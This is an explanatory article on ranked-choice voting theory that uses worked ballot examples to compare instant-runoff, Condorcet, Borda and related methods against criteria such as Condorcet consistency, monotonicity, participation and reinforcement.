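# Condorcet consistency, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives in ranked-choice voting

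## Ranked ballots, majority comparisons and the three criteria

In ranked voting, voters put the candidates in order of preference instead of marking a single name. Different counting methods can produce different winners from the same ballots. Social choice theory, the field of economics, mathematics and philosophy that studies how groups reach joint decisions, compares these methods by setting out conditions that a fair method ought to meet and checking which methods meet them. Three conditions come up often in arguments about ranked ballots. Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate who would beat every rival one against one should win. Monotonicity requires that gaining support should never cause a candidate to lose. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the choice between two candidates should not depend on what voters think of a third.

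The subject dates to the 1780s, when two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, proposed rival ways of finding the candidate with the best claim to a group's support. Several American states and cities now elect officials using ranked ballots.

### Ballots and profiles

A ranked ballot is one voter's list of the candidates from best to worst. Theorists usually idealise this list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, for example, requires a ranking to be complete, meaning that it orders every pair of candidates, and transitive, meaning that a voter who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Three candidates allow six such rankings, and four allow 24.

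Real ballots may not rank every candidate in order. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information*, voters there may rank as many or as few candidates as they like. If a voter skips one rank, the next choice moves up. Later choices don't count after two skipped ranks in a row, and if a voter gives two candidates the same rank, neither that choice nor any later one counts. A ballot that omits only the last candidate is equivalent to a complete one, so in a three-way race, ranking A first and B second is the same as ranking A, B, C.

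A ranking records only the order of a voter's preferences. Two voters may fill in identical ballots even if one finds L slightly better than C and the other cannot stand C.

The full set of ballots in an election is its profile. Ordinary election methods treat all voters alike, so it is enough to know how many voters chose each ranking. Here is a profile with 100 voters and three candidates, L, C and R:

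| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | L | C | R |
| 29 | C | L | R |
| 37 | R | C | L |

L, C and R can be read as left, centre and right, since L's supporters rank R last, R's supporters rank L last, and nobody ranks C last. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) give this profile in *Split Cycle* as a simplification of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The Center for Election Science's *The Spoiler Effect* uses the same numbers, with a Progressive, a Democrat and a Republican in place of L, C and R.

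A candidate's first preferences are the ballots that rank that candidate first. Here L has 34, C has 29 and R has 37. Under plurality, each voter marks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. With ranked ballots, the winner is the candidate with the most first preferences, so R wins here, although 63 of the 100 voters rank R last.

### The instant-runoff count

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) uses some of the lower rankings. Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting and the British the alternative vote.

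The count begins with first preferences, and a candidate with more than half of them wins at once. This happened in Alaska's November 2026 election for governor, where Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 percent of first preferences in the count of 13 November (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. They then recount and repeat the process until someone has a majority.

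In the 100-voter profile, no candidate has the 51 first preferences needed for a majority. C has the fewest and is eliminated. All 29 of C's supporters rank L second, so their ballots transfer to L, who beats R by 63 to 37. The other 71 voters all rank C second, but their second choices are never counted.

A count with three candidates never needs more than two rounds, so an example with more candidates shows the procedure better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one with 19 voters and four candidates. Seven voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five rank them B, C, D, A; four rank them D, B, C, A; and three rank them C, D, A, B.

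| Round | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | C goes out; 3 ballots pass to D |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | – | 7 | B goes out; 5 ballots pass to D |
| 3 | 7 | – | – | 12 | D wins |

The five ballots that leave B in the second round rank C next, but C is already out, so they go to D. D started third, so a runoff between the top two, like the one France uses to elect its president, would have matched A against B and elected A by 10 votes to 9. The two systems can differ in this way only when there are at least four candidates, because with three, dropping the last candidate leaves the top two.

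A ballot is "exhausted" once every candidate the voter ranked has been eliminated. It no longer counts, and a majority then means a majority of the remaining ballots. If all 29 of C's supporters in the 100-voter profile had ranked only C, R would beat L by 37 to 34, with 29 ballots exhausted. Rules differ on ties for last place. Alaska breaks them by lot, which can mean a coin flip or drawing straws. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, also break ties at random, while the version in the Stanford entry eliminates all the tied candidates together.

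Rules also differ on when the count stops. In Alaska, a count that goes past the first round continues until two candidates are left, whereas the textbook version ends as soon as someone has a majority. The winner is the same either way, because candidates lose ballots only when they are eliminated, and a candidate with more than half of the remaining ballots can never be in last place.

According to an MIT Election Lab explainer updated in June 2026, Australia uses IRV to elect its House of Representatives and India uses it to choose its president. In the United States, Alaska and Maine use it for statewide races, Hawaii for special federal and county elections, and three counties and 36 cities for local races. Alaska voters adopted it in 2020 and narrowly rejected a repeal in 2024. They rejected another in November 2026, as Lopez reported in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice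 voting, top-four primaries* (2026). Unofficial results in Percival put the vote against the second repeal at 53.52 percent.

### Head-to-head comparisons

A ranked ballot contains more information than an IRV count uses. A voter who ranks L first, C second and R third has stated a preference for L over C, L over R and C over R. The ballots from a single election therefore show who would win every possible two-way race, provided that voters would keep the same preferences.

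To compare X with Y, ignore everybody else and count how many voters rank X above Y and how many rank Y above X. By the usual convention, a voter who ranks X and leaves Y off the ballot prefers X, and a voter who leaves off both counts for neither. The margin of X over Y is the difference:

margin(X, Y) = (voters who rank X above Y) − (voters who rank Y above X)

A positive margin means that X beats Y, and the margin of Y over X is the same number with the sign reversed. The 100-voter profile gives these results:

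| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C against L | 66 to 34 | 32 |
| C against R | 63 to 37 | 26 |
| L against R | 63 to 37 | 26 |

The 66 votes for C over L come from C's 29 supporters and R's 37. The 63 votes for C over R come from C's supporters and L's.

C is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons. R loses to both rivals and is the Condorcet loser. On the same ballots, plurality elects R and IRV elects L, although majorities of 66 and 63 voters prefer C to them.

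Ties aside, IRV avoids the worst of these outcomes, electing a Condorcet loser. McCune and Wilson explain that the last round is a head-to-head contest, and a Condorcet loser loses all of those. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, a flaw Borda criticized in the eighteenth century.

### Majority cycles

There may be no Condorcet winner at all. Condorcet discovered this himself, and three voters are enough to show it:

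| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This produces a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative.

Every voter has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Only voter 1 belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, so only voter 1 has to prefer A to C. The other two voters prefer C to A.

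A cycle can occur without perfect symmetry or close results. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist who argue for electing Condorcet winners, give an example in which 35 percent of voters rank three candidates x, y, z; 34 percent rank them y, z, x; and 31 percent rank them z, x, y. In this example, 66 percent prefer x to y, 69 percent prefer y to z, and 65 percent prefer z to x. Anyone who wants to elect the Condorcet winner therefore also needs a rule for elections without one, which Foley and Maskin call a completion rule.

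Cycles cannot occur when voters' preferences are "single-peaked", a condition the economist Duncan Black considered in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when candidates stand along a line, such as the line from left to right in politics, and voters like candidates less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Let X be the favourite of the voter in the exact middle of the electorate, and let Y be any candidate to the right of X. Everyone whose favourite is X or someone further left prefers X to Y, and these voters are more than half of the total. The same argument works for a candidate to the left of X, so X beats every other candidate and is the Condorcet winner.

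The 100-voter profile is an example of this. If the voters are lined up from left to right, with L's 34 supporters first, then C's 29, then R's 37, the fiftieth and fifty-first voters both favour C.

Real voters' preferences are not so orderly, but cycles still seem uncommon. *BallotRank* (2026), which tests a new counting method on records of past elections, reports a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections.

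### The Borda count

Borda wanted to use the whole of each ranking. With three candidates, the Borda count gives a candidate 2 points for each ballot that ranks the candidate first, 1 point for each second place and nothing for third. The candidate with the most points wins. In the 100-voter profile the scores are:

- L: 2 × 34 + 1 × 29 = 97
- C: 2 × 29 + 1 × 71 = 129
- R: 2 × 37 = 74

C wins comfortably despite having the fewest first preferences. With n candidates, first place is worth n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and so on down to zero. Some writers, including Foley and Maskin, give 3, 2 and 1 points in a three-way race, which adds one point per voter to every score and changes no result.

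The same scores can be computed from the head-to-head contests. A ballot gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so with three candidates, first place earns two points and second place earns one. A candidate's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes they would receive across all their head-to-head contests. C gets 66 votes against L and 63 against R, for a total of 129. L gets 34 against C and 63 against R, for a total of 97.

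Condorcet and Borda start from the same contests, but Condorcet looks at whether a candidate wins each one, while Borda adds up the candidate's votes across all of them. The two approaches agree on C in the 100-voter profile, but they can produce different winners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 21 voters and four candidates, C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B also beats A by 13 to 8 and ranks above D on every ballot. The Borda scores are 44 for B and 38 for C. Condorcet's and Borda's followers still disagree about whether B's one-vote loss to C should outweigh its unanimous win over D.

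### The three criteria

A voting method satisfies a criterion only if it does so on every possible profile. A single profile on which it violates the criterion is enough to show that it fails, even if it would give unobjectionable results in nearly every real election. Showing that a method satisfies a criterion requires a proof that covers all profiles.

**Condorcet consistency.** A method meets this criterion, and is called a Condorcet method, if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The argument for the criterion is that if anyone else wins, more than half of the voters with a preference between the two would rather have had the Condorcet winner. The criterion requires nothing when the majorities form a cycle that leaves no Condorcet winner.

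A voting method satisfies **monotonicity** if a winning candidate still wins after some voters move that candidate up on their ballots, keeping the other candidates in the same order, and no other ballots change. Under a method that fails this criterion, a candidate can lose because they gained support.

**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** is the principle, as Foley and Maskin put it, that if the serious contest is between X and Y, voters' feelings about some Z should not affect it. The name comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who made the principle famous in 1951, and writers use it for two requirements. The first is that the collective order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y. The second is that removing a losing candidate never changes the winner. People who complain about a "spoiler" usually have the second in mind, since a spoiler is a loser without whom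 somebody else would have won.

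## How instant runoff can eliminate the candidate a majority prefers to each rival

In the 100-voter profile, C would beat either rival head to head but is eliminated first, because each elimination depends only on first preferences among the candidates still in the race. A ballot that ranks R first and C second adds one vote to R's total and none to C's, just as if the voter had ranked C last. C's head-to-head wins depend on such second choices, which the first-round totals don't include.

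Morton (2025) generalises this in *The Australian Vote*, a defence of IRV and its multi-winner relative. In any IRV count, a ballot that reaches one of the final two candidates stays there until the end, so officials could delete every ranking below that name without changing the winner. In the 100-voter profile, this would delete every second choice for C.

A rule can eliminate candidates one at a time without eliminating the Condorcet winner. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, compare IRV with the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places. In the 100-voter profile, 63 voters rank R last and 37 rank L last, so the Coombs rule eliminates R, and C then beats L by 66 to 34. Grofman and Feld prove that when preferences are single-peaked, the Coombs rule elects the Condorcet winner for any number of candidates.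 Only the candidates at the two ends of the line can be ranked last. If the Condorcet winner is at one end, a majority must rank that candidate first and the candidate at the other end last. The Condorcet winner therefore never has the most last places.

### The exact condition with three candidates

Leaving ties aside, IRV misses a Condorcet winner in a three-candidate race exactly when that candidate has the fewest first preferences.

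Suppose C is the Condorcet winner. If C reaches the final round, C wins, because that round is a head-to-head contest. C can therefore lose only by being eliminated earlier. In a three-way race, the only elimination before the final round removes the candidate with the fewest first preferences.

Suppose C has the fewest first preferences. No rival can have more than half of the first preferences, because that rival would then beat C head to head. The count therefore cannot end in the first round, and C is eliminated.

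The proof also covers ballots that leave candidates off. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* with 480 voters, 50 of whom rank only one candidate. A has 180 first preferences, B has 170 and C has 130. C is eliminated, and B beats A by 240 to 230. But 130 of A's supporters and 120 of B's rank C second, so C would have won head-to-head against A by 250 to 220 and against B by 260 to 190.

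McCune and Wilson point out that whenever a three-way race has a Condorcet winner and IRV elects somebody else, a Condorcet method would have elected the candidate with the fewest first preferences. They doubt that voters would often accept this.

### The one-third guarantee

With four candidates, a Condorcet winner may have no first preferences. In Morton's example, 40 percent of voters rank the candidates A, C, B, D; 35 percent rank them B, C, D, A; and 25 percent rank them D, C, B, A. C beats A with 60 percent, B with 65 percent and D with 75 percent. In the IRV count, C is eliminated first with zero votes, then D, and B beats A by 60 percent to 40.

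Morton proves that a Condorcet winner, C, with more than a third of first preferences always wins under IRV. C's total cannot fall while C is in the race, since a ballot moves only when its current candidate is eliminated. If C were last among three or more remaining candidates, each of the others would also hold more than a third of the ballots, and the totals would add up to more than all the votes cast. C therefore reaches the last two and, as the Condorcet winner, wins.

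The count could end sooner only if a rival, say A, gained a majority of the remaining ballots. Every ballot that prefers C to A is still in the count because C is, so a majority for A would mean that A beats C head to head. That is impossible because C is the Condorcet winner.

The guarantee also applies to a Condorcet winner who passes one third through transfers. The threshold cannot be lower. Among 101 voters, a Condorcet winner with 33 first preferences is eliminated if the two rivals have 34 each, while 34 would have been enough to win.

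### The centre squeeze

This failure usually happens to a moderate candidate with a rival on each side. Electowiki's *Center squeeze* quotes Samuel Merrill's 1984 description of a centrist "squeezed by surrounding opponents" who gets few first-place votes and is eliminated. In a simple model of this, voters are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and each ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The candidates stand at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.72.

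The boundary between the supporters of two neighbouring candidates is halfway between them. Here the boundaries fall at 0.40 and 0.61, which gives the following results:

| Candidate | First preferences | Against 0.50, head to head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | loses 40 to 60 |
| 0.50 | 21% | – |
| 0.72 | 39% | loses 39 to 61 |

Instant runoff eliminates the middle candidate first, even though that candidate is the Condorcet winner. The remaining two candidates then split the voters at 0.51, and the candidate at 0.30 wins with 51 percent.

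The middle candidate could not have escaped by moving a little. If the rivals stand at a and b, with the middle candidate at m between them, the middle candidate's share of first preferences is

(m + b)/2 − (a + m)/2 = (b − a)/2.

The position m cancels out because moving left wins voters from the left-hand rival and loses equally many to the right-hand one. The share therefore depends only on the distance between the rivals, and it exceeds one third only if that distance is more than two thirds of the line.

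Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that, when voters are spread evenly along the line, the IRV winner lies between 1/6 and 5/6 if any candidate does. Suppose eliminations have left only one candidate, x, in that range. If x has rivals on both sides, they are more than two thirds apart, so x has more than a third of the vote and cannot be last. If all the remaining rivals are on one side, x is closer to the middle than any of them and has a majority. Under plurality, by contrast, a candidate anywhere except the exact ends of the line can win against some set of rivals.

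This rules out extreme winners when a moderate is available, but it still allows the centre squeeze. If the candidates are at 0.18, 0.50 and 0.83, their first preferences are 34, 32.5 and 33.5 percent. The middle candidate is eliminated and 0.18 wins narrowly, although 66 percent of voters prefer 0.50 to 0.18. A Condorcet method would always elect the candidate nearest the middle in this setting.

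Extra candidates on the wings can make the squeeze worse. Grofman and Feld show that with single-peaked preferences and at most four candidates, IRV is at least as likely as plurality to elect the Condorcet winner. With five, IRV can be less likely to do so. In an example from Tomlinson and colleagues, candidates stand at 0.01, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 1. The candidate at 0.50 leads with 30 percent and would win under plurality. Under IRV, the two outermost candidates are eliminated first, and their ballots raise the candidates at 0.20 and 0.80 to 35 percent each, leaving the candidate at 0.50 in last place.

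Polarisation removes even the protection against extremes. Tomlinson and colleagues consider electorates symmetric about the centre, with more than a third of voters in the leftmost quarter of the line and more than a third in the rightmost quarter. If a candidate stands close enough to each end, each wing can keep more than a third of the vote until the end of the count, and no centrist can win.

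All these models assume that voters rank every candidate, and a centrist's head-to-head victories depend on those full rankings. Suppose that L's and R's supporters in the 100-voter profile had each marked only their favourite. C would then lose to L by 34 to 29 and to R by 37 to 29. L would be the Condorcet winner, and IRV would still elect L. Those 71 voters may still prefer C as a second choice, but no method can use a preference that is not on the ballot.

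McCune and colleagues find this effect in simulations that place voters on a line of length 1 using answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American political survey. In their Alaska model, with complete ballots, four candidates and an electorate split into two camps, the IRV winner stood on average 0.132 from the median voter, compared with 0.097 for the Condorcet winner. The researchers then had voters leave off candidates who were too far from them, with the cut-off set so that about a third of voters ranked only one candidate, as in comparable American elections. In most states, the gap between the two averages nearly vanished. It shrank less when voters shortened their ballots at random. The size of the centre squeeze in practice therefore depends partly on why people stop ranking, and the researchers do not know which pattern is closer to real behaviour.

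### What instant runoff does guarantee

IRV never elects the candidate with the fewest first preferences, because it eliminates that candidate in the first round unless another candidate has already won with a majority.

Instant runoff does not elect a Condorcet loser, because that candidate would have to win a head-to-head final, but this depends on how officials handle ties. Suppose four voters rank A first, three rank the candidates B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. Eliminating everyone tied for last place would remove B and C together and elect A, whom six of the ten voters rank last. If officials instead break the tie by lot, A faces B or C in the final and loses 6 to 4.

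IRV also guarantees that if more than half of voters rank every member of a set of candidates above everyone outside it, the winner comes from that set, even if those voters order the members differently. Their ballots transfer only between members while any remain, so no outsider can gain a majority. Once only one member remains, that candidate holds all of these ballots and wins. Morton calls such a set a stable coalition. In Morton's example, A has 45 percent of first preferences, B has 30 percent, several minor candidates share the other 25, and everyone outside A's camp ranks A last. Plurality elects A, but under IRV the minor candidates' ballots end up with B, who wins with 55 percent.

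In the 100-voter profile, the 63 supporters of L and C form such a majority, so R cannot win. The guarantee does not determine whether L or C wins, and IRV elects L.

### Other kinds of weak winner

A candidate can avoid being the Condorcet loser and still look like a poor choice. McCune and Wilson studied how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates by four other measures:

- the lowest Borda score;
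- last place under Bucklin voting, which adds second choices to first choices if nobody has a majority of first choices;
- the most last-place rankings;
- the greatest total distance from the voters, in models that give everyone a position.

In one example with 19 voters, six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. C has the fewest first preferences, five, and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. Yet A has the lowest Borda score, 16 against 23 for B and 18 for C, and the most last-place rankings, nine. The example doesn't show IRV eliminating a Condorcet winner, because there isn't one: a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

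McCune and Wilson calculated the probabilities directly for random electorates. In the "impartial culture" model, each voter picks one of the six rankings at random, and in the "impartial anonymous culture" model, every possible profile is equally likely. For electorates with positions, they simulated 100,000 elections per model. The table gives the percentage of elections with complete ballots in which IRV elected the weakest candidate.

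| Voters | Lowest Borda score | Bucklin loser | Most last places | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.81 | 7.18 | 7.18 | – |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.78 | 4.99 | 6.38 | – |
| One line, one central cluster | 1.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| One line, two equal camps | 8.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two issues, two equal camps on each | 12.08 | 2.15 | 8.53 | 2.70 |

The zeros can be proved. When three candidates stand on a line and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle candidate last. One of the other two must therefore have more than half of the last places and lose both head-to-head contests. IRV cannot elect such a candidate, called a Condorcet loser.

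A low Borda score is stronger evidence of a mistake than having the most last places. A candidate whom 51 percent of voters rank first and 49 percent rank last can have the most last places and still be the Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, because it gets more than half the votes in every head-to-head contest. McCune and Wilson attribute the high Borda figures in polarised electorates mainly to the centre squeeze.

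Incomplete ballots change the results again. When each simulated voter had a 35 percent chance of ranking only one candidate, IRV elected the candidate farthest from the voters in 21.2 percent of elections in the two-issue, two-camp model. Condorcet methods chose that candidate about as often with incomplete ballots.

In real elections, instant runoff rarely elected a candidate who ranked last by another measure. McCune and Wilson reduced each of 401 American ranked-choice elections to its last three remaining candidates and filled in the incomplete ballots in proportion to the complete ones. Instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score once, the Bucklin loser nine times and the candidate with the most last-place rankings 11 times.

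## How gaining votes can cost the instant-runoff winner the election

In the 100-voter profile, IRV eliminates C first and elects L. Suppose nine of R's 37 supporters move L from the bottom of their ballots to the top, changing their ranking from R, C, L to L, R, C, and no other ballot changes.

| Count | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences before | 34 | 29 | 37 |
| First preferences after | 43 | 29 | 28 |
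| New final round | 43 | 57 | – |

L now has a clear lead, but R has dropped one vote below C and is eliminated. All 28 remaining R ballots rank C second, so C wins by 57 to 43. L has lost the election by gaining nine first preferences, a result known as an upward monotonicity failure.

L can beat R but not C, so L needs R to survive the first round. The nine voters who switched to L had been keeping R ahead of C.

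Whether L loses by gaining votes depends on how many voters switch. If k of R's supporters switch to L, L has 34 + k first preferences, R has 37 − k and C has 29. R falls below C only when k is at least 9. When k is 8, R and C tie on 29 and the tie-break decides the election, because L beats R by 71 to 29 if C is eliminated, but C beats L by 58 to 42 if R is eliminated. In a final between C and L, C has 66 − k votes and L has 34 + k, so C wins by 51 to 49 when k is 15 and they tie at 50 each when k is 16. When k is 17 or more, L has an outright majority. L therefore wins with up to 41 first preferences, loses with 43 to 49, and wins again with 51 or more.

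### The condition for three candidates

The same reasoning gives an exact test for any three-way race in which every voter ranks all the candidates and no candidate has a first-round majority. Let W be the winner, S the other finalist and E the eliminated candidate. Of the n voters, w rank W first, s rank S first and e rank E first. Ties are ignored.

Most kinds of extra support cannot hurt W. Moving W from third place to second changes no first preferences, so E is still eliminated and W still beats S. Moving W to the top of ballots that ranked E first only weakens E. W can lose only by taking first preferences from S. More than s − e ballots must move, so that S drops below E, and E must then beat W head to head.

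E must hold more than a quarter of first preferences, because the move leaves E's total unchanged, E wins the new count, and the winner of a three-way IRV count always has more than a quarter. The losing finalist has fewer than half of the first preferences, so the winner and the eliminated candidate together have more than half. The winner has more first preferences than the eliminated candidate, and therefore more than a quarter of the total.

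E must also have beaten W head to head before the move, since raising W on some ballots can't give E more votes in that comparison. Together, e > n/4 and a head-to-head win for E over W guarantee that raising W on some set of ballots produces the failure. The first ballots to change are those of S's supporters who rank W second. They already prefer W to E, so moving W to the top of their ballots doesn't change E's result against W. If there are too few of them to push S below E, W can also be moved to the top of some ballots that rank S first and E second, until S is one vote below E. S's remaining e − 1 ballots then all rank E second and pass to E in the final. This gives E 2e − 1 votes, which is a majority when e is more than a quarter of a large electorate. In the example, E's total is 29 + 28 = 57.

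Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg (1996), in *The likelihood of monotonicity paradoxes in run-off elections*, use a slightly different condition, which they credit to earlier work by Berg and Lepelley: some rival must beat the winner head to head and hold more than a quarter of first preferences. The two forms are equivalent because W beat S in the final, so the rival can only be E. Miller (2017), in *Closeness matters*, states the condition in terms of the eliminated candidate and derives the same threshold by algebra. The 100-voter profile meets the condition because C has 29 first preferences and beats L by 66 to 34.

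This failure is closely tied to the centre squeeze. If a squeezed Condorcet winner has more than a quarter of first preferences, the race is also vulnerable to an upward monotonicity failure. By Condorcet's standard, the result is just as unfair to a squeezed candidate with 20 percent, but the IRV winner then cannot lose by gaining support.

The other way this failure can happen is through a majority cycle. In Miller's example, 38 voters rank the candidates S, E, W; 32 rank them W, S, E; and 30 rank them E, W, S. Majorities prefer S to E by 70 to 30, E to W by 68 to 32, and W to S by 62 to 38. E has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, so W beats S in the final round. If nine of the 38 move W to the top, S falls to 29 first choices and is eliminated instead, and E beats W by 59 to 41. If the instant-runoff winner is also the Condorcet winner, extra support cannot make that candidate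 lose a three-way race.

### Winning by losing support

The 100-voter example, read in reverse, shows a downward monotonicity failure, in which a losing candidate wins by losing support. In the changed profile, L has 43 first preferences, C has 29 and R has 28, and C wins. If two of the nine voters who rank L, R, C move L below R, R rises to 30, C is eliminated with 29, and L beats R by 70 to 30.

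Every upward failure becomes a downward failure when the change runs the other way, but the two conditions pick out different profiles. With W, S and E as before, the loser who can gain is S, because E would still go out first after losing support. S has to hand first preferences to E until W is in last place. If k ballots move, E needs e + k > w and S needs s − k > w. Adding these gives s + e > 2w, so W must have less than a third of first preferences. Two more requirements follow:

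- More than w − e of S's supporters must rank E second, since only their ballots can pass from S to E.
- S must then beat E in the final. E will have just over w first preferences and will also collect the ballots that rank W first and E second, and the total must stay below n/2.

These conditions match those in Lepelley and colleagues and in Miller. Since W has less than a third of first preferences and S has less than half, E must have more than a sixth. Downward failures can therefore occur in races where the third candidate has too few first preferences for an upward failure.

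The same set of ballots can allow a winner to lose by gaining votes and a loser to win by losing them. In Miller's cycle of 38, 32 and 30 voters, W wins, but would lose if nine of S's 38 supporters moved W to the top. If three of those 38 instead dropped S below E, the first preferences would be 35 for S, 33 for E and 32 for W, so W would be eliminated and S would beat E by 67 to 33.

Both papers prove that downward failures cannot occur in three-way races with single-peaked preferences. Nobody then ranks the middle candidate last, and each candidate fails in that role:

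- If W is in the middle, none of S's supporters rank E second, because that would put W last.
- If S is in the middle, E's ballots all go to S, so W could win only with a first-round majority.
- If E is in the middle, all of W's supporters rank E second, so w must be below n/4. But W and E together would then have less than half the first preferences, too few for W to beat S.

Upward monotonicity failures can occur even when voters' preferences are single-peaked, as in the original 100-voter profile. They require only a middle candidate who comes last with more than a quarter of first preferences.

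### Voters who would do better at home

The nine R supporters could also have changed the result by not voting. With 91 voters, L has 34 first preferences, C has 29 and R has 28. R is eliminated and C beats L by 57 to 34. The nine prefer C to L, so they do better by staying home than by voting honestly. This is a no-show paradox, a violation of the participation criterion.

Abstaining works over a wider range than switching to L because voters who stay home add nothing to L's total. C would win if anywhere from 9 to 31 of R's supporters stayed home.

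According to *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021), Fishburn and Brams coined the term "no-show paradox" for violations of what is now called negative involvement, and Moulin later applied it to violations of participation in general. The distinction matters for IRV, which satisfies positive involvement but fails negative involvement.

IRV satisfies positive involvement, which means that adding ballots that rank the winner first never makes that candidate lose. The new ballots stay with the winner in every round and leave every other candidate's total unchanged, so the same candidates are eliminated in the same order, unless the winner now reaches a majority sooner. Nine extra voters who rank L first would take nothing from R, so C would still be eliminated, but nine voters who switch from R to L take away the votes that kept R in the race.

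Negative involvement requires that adding ballots that rank a losing candidate last never makes that candidate win. IRV fails this requirement in the same example. C wins among the 91 voters, but if nine more voters rank the candidates R, C, L, then L wins. The new ballots lift R above C in first-choice votes, which eliminates C, the only candidate who could beat L.

*The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) gives the conditions under which this can happen. The loser who benefits must be the candidate with the most first preferences, and the new voters must rank the weakest candidate first. The benefiting candidate must also have more than twice as many first preferences as there are ballots ranking the IRV winner first and the weakest candidate second. The 91-voter profile has no such ballots, so the condition holds, and adding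 2 to 34 R, C, L ballots elects L.

The number of added ballots can be much larger. McCune and Wilson illustrate the paradox with a Minneapolis council race in which the third-placed candidate had 668 first preferences and the two leaders had about 3,600 each. Adding 3,000 ballots that rank the third-placed candidate first and the runner-up last makes the runner-up win. This shows that the profile is open to the paradox, but that many extra votes for the weakest candidate were unlikely.

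### Smith's theorem

Smith (1973) proved in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* that the monotonicity problem affects every method that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest positional score, not only IRV. A positional score gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. With three candidates, any such scale can be rewritten as 1 point for first place, t for second and 0 for third, with t between 0 and 1. IRV uses t = 0, the Coombs rule uses t = 1, and Baldwin's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, uses t = ½.

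Smith's proof uses one example that works for every value of t. *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* gives the ballots, cast by 37 voters:

| Ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 11 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 |

Before the change, A scores 14 + 11t, B scores 12 + 13t and C scores 11 + 13t. C is last for every t, and A then beats B 22 to 15. Six voters then move A up one place: three change from B, A, C to A, B, C, and three from C, B, A to C, A, B. A's score rises to 17 + 11t, B's falls to 9 + 13t and C's stays the same. B is now last for every t, and C beats A 20 to 17.

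B and C get the same number of second places, both before and after the change, so t cancels when comparing them and first preferences alone decide which of them is eliminated. If the six ballots change one at a time, raising A on one of them must stop A from winning. The example extends to more candidates if every voter ranks the extra ones at the bottom in the same order, since they are eliminated before the other three.

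A method that always elects Condorcet winners can still make a winner lose by gaining votes. *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012) notes that Baldwin's rule is Condorcet consistent although the Borda count is not, and describes the loss of monotonicity as a drawback of elimination rounds that make manipulation somewhat harder. But Baldwin's rule can fail in this way only when the original profile has no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner who moves up on some ballots remains the Condorcet winner. Smith's example begins with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but IRV can fail without a cycle.

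The theorem also depends on eliminating only the lowest scorer. Nanson's rule removes every candidate whose Borda score is average or below. On Smith's ballots, it eliminates B and C together and elects A, both before and after the change. Felsenthal and Nurmi show that Nanson's rule never violates monotonicity with three candidates, though it can with more.

### Winning both halves and losing the whole

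Reinforcement requires that a candidate who wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups combine. IRV fails this too. Divide the 100 voters into two districts of 50:

| Ranking | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, R | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| C, L, R | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| R, C, L | 24 | 13 | 37 |

In the north, L is eliminated and C beats R 26 to 24. In the south, R is eliminated and C beats L 28 to 22. C wins both districts, but in the combined count C is eliminated first and L wins.

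The reinforcement paradox requires the districts to eliminate candidates in different orders. If both eliminated the same candidate in each round, their totals could be added and the winner of both would win the whole election. Because elimination orders can differ, McCune and Wilson (2025) point out in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that officials cannot find an IRV winner by adding up local results. They need the full rankings from every precinct, whereas a plurality or Borda count needs only each precinct's totals.

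To win both parts, a candidate who comes last in first preferences must again have more than a quarter of them overall, because winning the IRV count in each part takes more than a quarter of the first preferences there. McCune and Wilson's remaining conditions concern second preferences.

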